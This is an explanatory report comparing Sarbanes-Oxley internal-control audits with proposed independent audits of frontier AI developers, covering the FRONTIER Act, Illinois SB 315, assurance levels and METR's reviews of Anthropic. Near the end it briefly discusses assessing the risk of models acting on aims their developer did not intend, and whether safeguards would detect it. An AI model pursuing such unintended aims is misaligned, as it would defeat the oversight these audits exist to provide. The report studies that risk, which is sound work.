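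The AI industry has no agreed counterpart to "material misstatement", so the grade an AI developer gives a weakness in its controls depends on which counterpart it picks.

| What counts as material | Grade for the two early releases |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe as SB 53 defines it: one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage | Probably a deficiency, since few managers would see a reasonable possibility of this from some days of internal use |
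| A materially false statement in the company's safety report | A material weakness if the report would have stated that all testing came first |
| A model above a danger threshold in use without the safeguards that the framework requires | A material weakness if either model might have been above the threshold |

If a material weakness is defined only in terms of catastrophe, managers will almost never report one before a catastrophe happens. The definition based on false statements is closest to the Act, but a company could avoid it by saying less about its testing. The definition based on danger thresholds seems the most usable, because auditors could apply it from the company's records.

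Suppose one of the two models was a small update to a model that had already passed its tests. That lapse alone would be a deficiency. Suppose the other was far more capable than any earlier model, and staff used it for nine days with access to the company's code. That lapse is a material weakness, because nobody knew during those nine days whether the model had crossed a threshold. It is still a material weakness even though the tests later found nothing alarming, just as a missing signature is still a control failure when the entry is correct. The company could argue for a lower grade if it had kept the model on a closed system and monitored everything it did.

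Even this definition leaves companies much discretion because each sets its own danger thresholds, so two developers with identical lapses could honestly report different grades.

### Box-ticking and unreported weaknesses

A common complaint about Section 404 is that it produces box-ticking, in which staff collect signatures and screenshots to prove that a control took place and nobody asks whether it would catch anything. In the invented example, an auditor could confirm that the other 18 models had completed their tests on time without noticing that the tests were too easy.

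Managers also have a reason to grade their own failures leniently, since only a material weakness has to appear in the annual report. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, looked for signs of this in companies that later corrected accounting errors caused by weak controls. The weaknesses must have existed while the false figures stood, but only about a third of the companies had disclosed a weakness at the time, and the share fell over the years. Large companies and companies that needed to raise money were less likely to disclose.

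The sample contains only companies whose errors came to light, so it does not give the rate for companies in general. Some managers may also have missed weaknesses that were obvious only afterwards, but this is hardly a defence of the assessment, because its purpose is to find weaknesses.

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no evidence that companies correcting their accounts were punished more if they had not disclosed their control weaknesses beforehand. Lawsuits and changes of management were more common at the companies that had disclosed them. An AI law that required developers to publish material weaknesses would probably have the same result unless it penalised silence more than disclosure.

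Defenders of the assessment reply that finding and fixing a weakness is useful even if the company discloses it badly. There is some evidence that fixing weaknesses helps. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) found that companies that repaired their reported weaknesses later produced more reliable earnings figures than companies that did not. But the companies that made repairs had disclosed their problems, and may have acted partly because investors were watching.

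The AI developer in the example could change its system so that nobody can open a new model until the last test result is in. This would prevent a third early release whether or not the public heard about the first two. But if the developer keeps the first two releases private, only its own managers and directors can press for the change, and they also want the next model in use quickly.

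## The outside auditor's opinion and its cost

Managers who assess their own controls have reasons to be lenient, so Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to test the controls and publish an opinion on them.

### What the auditor tests

The same firm audits the accounts and the controls in one combined audit. If it had to vouch only for the accounts, it could ignore many of the company's procedures. To give an opinion on the controls, it must also test whether they are well designed and whether staff follow them, as GAO explains in *Compliance Costs Are Higher for Larger Companies but More Burdensome for Smaller Ones* (2025).

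One material weakness at year-end is enough for an adverse opinion, which states that the controls are not effective. Investors can read the opinion, but it brings no automatic fine. The accounts may still be accurate, because the auditor also checks the figures directly and can have errors corrected before publication. Conversely, Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told a House subcommittee that a company can have effective controls while its accounts contain material misstatements.

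### The client pays

Section 201 bars an auditor from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems or doing its internal audit. The auditor may give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it. The partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year.

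The client still pays for the audit itself, so an auditor that gives an adverse opinion risks losing the fee. To offset this risk, the Act requires the PCAOB to inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick audits and judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They publish the failures they find in individual audits, but their criticisms of a firm's general quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

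On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved amendments to the PCAOB's quality control standard for audit firms, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The standard will require audit firms to maintain something like internal controls over their own audits.

### What the opinion costs

Auditors charge one fee for the combined audit, so the bill doesn't show the price of the controls opinion separately. GAO instead examined audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption from Section 404(b) between 2019 and 2023. The median fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. It had already risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a practice audit. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

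Some companies report much steeper increases. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours the company's auditor spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's evolving requirements. PCAOB officials replied that the auditing standard had not changed since 2007.

Companies also spend money on their own staff and software. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million a year on this internal work. Those with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million. These costs rise much more slowly than revenue, so small companies spend the largest share of their revenue on them.

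*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev 2010) has the best design for separating the Act's effects from everything else that happened after 2002. Companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands had to comply from 2004, while otherwise similar companies just below that line did not. Iliev found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but imposed costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. His result measures the effect of all of Section 404, not just the auditor's opinion, because companies below the line were then also exempt from management's assessment. It also comes from the rule's first years, which were the most expensive.

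Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act. Costs had fallen over time and financial reporting seemed to have improved, but they found only weak evidence that the Act caused the improvement. They could not say whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs.

### How often the auditor gives warning

An auditor's opinion on controls should be most useful before anyone knows the accounts are wrong. A 2023 study cited by GAO looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion while the false figures were uncorrected or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public.

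These figures understate what the audits achieve because they leave out companies that fixed their controls in time to avoid publishing false numbers. Even so, the record is poor for an established profession with detailed accounting rules.

The SEC found that from 2014 to 2016, about 2.5% of small companies exempt from the auditor's opinion made material corrections each year, against 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that needed one. The opinion may have made little difference, or auditors may have found the kind of errors at mid-sized companies that went unnoticed at the exempt ones.

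### The dispute over exemptions

Cunningham was one of several witnesses who urged Congress in June 2025 to narrow Section 404(b). He argued that companies design controls to be easy to audit, and that documenting them takes auditors' time away from difficult accounting judgements. He conceded that reducing the manipulation of earnings was perhaps the Act's greatest success. Allen (2025) presented evidence that the requirement may reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young companies. The subcommittee's chair, Ann Wagner, called the requirement "a duplicative audit".

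Representative David Scott replied that undermining the Act would reduce investors' confidence, particularly in smaller companies, as PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets* reports. Some evidence supports him. GAO cites studies in which newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties had to sell their shares at a larger discount. But those companies were excused from other disclosures too, so the missing audit may explain only part of the discount.

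In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies.

| Value of shares held by the public | Auditor's opinion now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $75 million | Exempt | Exempt |
| $75 million to $700 million, revenue under $100 million | Exempt | Exempt |
| $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required | Exempt |
| $700 million to $2 billion | Required | Exempt |
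| $2 billion or more | Required | Required |

At present, newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion are also exempt for up to five years. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) notes that under the proposal, a company would need to exceed the $2 billion threshold for two consecutive years before the requirement applied. The SEC estimates that 19.2% of companies would remain covered, but that they account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

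Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that Congress meant the lighter rules as a temporary aid for new companies, while the proposal would make them the permanent default for about 81% of companies. Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes* urges companies not to relax their controls in the meantime, though Frazier & Deeter is an accounting firm with an interest in selling work on those controls. The comment period closed on 20 July, and the SEC had not adopted a final rule by autumn.

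### Limiting audits to the largest AI developers

The complaint about the cost to small companies mostly disappears if an AI law covers only the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would require its more demanding check only of developers that have taken in over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI within three years. If a thorough safety audit cost $20 million a year, about ninety times the median fee increase in GAO's sample, three years of audits would cost at most 0.6% of what such a developer spends on AI in that time.

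The bill's lower tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The same audit would cost a developer at that threshold more than its revenue, but only 6% of its AI spending. The bill's audit is narrower and would probably be much cheaper.

Size is a worse guide to danger in AI than in finance. If a small listed company publishes false accounts, its investors can lose only what they put in, so the SEC can exempt four companies in five and still cover most of investors' money. The harm a model could do depends on its capabilities, and a developer with little revenue could release a very capable one. A rule confined to the largest developers is affordable for the companies it covers, but someone would have to keep checking whether it still covers the most dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds every two years, but officials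 may only raise them.

Thresholds also encourage avoidance. According to Cunningham, some companies buy back shares, or borrow instead of issuing new shares, to stay below the limit for Section 404(b). The FRONTIER Act makes one form of avoidance harder by adding together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

### Audit laws and bills for AI

Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028.

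Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to verify developers' safety practices, and early versions offered some protection from lawsuits to developers that passed. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would restrict their conflicts of interest.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two different checks, and the largest developers would need both. It went to committee in July and remains a bill.

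| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Who receives the full report | The developer | The developer and the department |

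The compliance audit resembles Section 404(b) more closely. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe any material departure from the framework and sign the report. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the findings. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

The licensed verifier has a much harder job than any financial auditor. It has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which might mean weighing faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. The bill requires verifiers to report any "material weakness" but does not define the term. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own methods and measures, so two verifiers could follow their approved plans and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer would then have reason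 to hire the more lenient one.

The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct has caused death or serious injury. This protection may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, since few could survive a billion-dollar claim. But a careless verifier would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits, so the threat of losing its licence would have to keep it careful. The department must revoke the licence if models the verifier approved prove unsafe, unless the verifier had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy.

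These audits depend on people qualified to do them. The compliance auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing approaches" and have "demonstrated competence", but frontier AI auditing has no settled methods like those accountants use, and no common qualification for auditors. The White House accord leaves the same gap. The law professor Stavros Gadinis argues for independent standard-setting as well as independent auditing, so that developers would no longer write the standards they are judged by.

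### Four levels of assurance

An audit deserves less trust if the auditors rely on what the company tells them than if they check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the two kinds of audit apart.

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI.
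- Level 2 gives the auditor more confidential information and covers risks across the company, with less reliance on the company's statements. They recommend it soon for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 takes still less for granted. It is not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.
- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

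Level 4 would go beyond Sarbanes-Oxley. Financial auditors offer only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and managers who conspire and forge documents can still deceive them.

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable opinion. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain from a larger market for audits.

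### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has perhaps come closest so far to giving an outside auditor's opinion on a frontier developer's safety claims. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

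In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

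An accountant might compare this to a company with accurate figures and an adverse opinion on its controls. A reader of the opinion learns that the immediate danger seemed low and that Anthropic's evidence could not be relied on for much more.

The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a company with a veto could suppress a harsher review, and the public might never hear of it.

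Later engagements have different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on this access. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second conclusion would have been much harder for an outsider to reach from Anthropic's published report alone.

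More access created another problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private, but PCAOB inspectors can read them, while METR has no such inspector. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this problem for licensed verifiers, because officials could see the unredacted reports and decide whether a redaction went too far.

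METR's independence is also in dispute. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff would probably fail the independence test that the law applies to accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The criticism of social ties would apply to many competent evaluators, because the field is small. The complaint about authority is more serious, and a law could remedy it by giving the auditor a right of access.

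Anthropic has set its own conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also uses Accenture, a large consulting firm. Under a rule like Section 201, Accenture's eligibility to evaluate Anthropic would depend on what else it sells to the company.

### Models that change between audits

Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. METR's November review of automated research described models from almost four months earlier. Illinois will require only one audit a year.

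That may be enough for a company's decision procedures, which change more slowly than its models. For the models, Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring, fresh reviews after major changes, and a list of the conditions under which each finding holds. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires licensed verifiers to send a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. METR's October opinion was also conditional, because it rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities and so does not extend to a much more capable successor.
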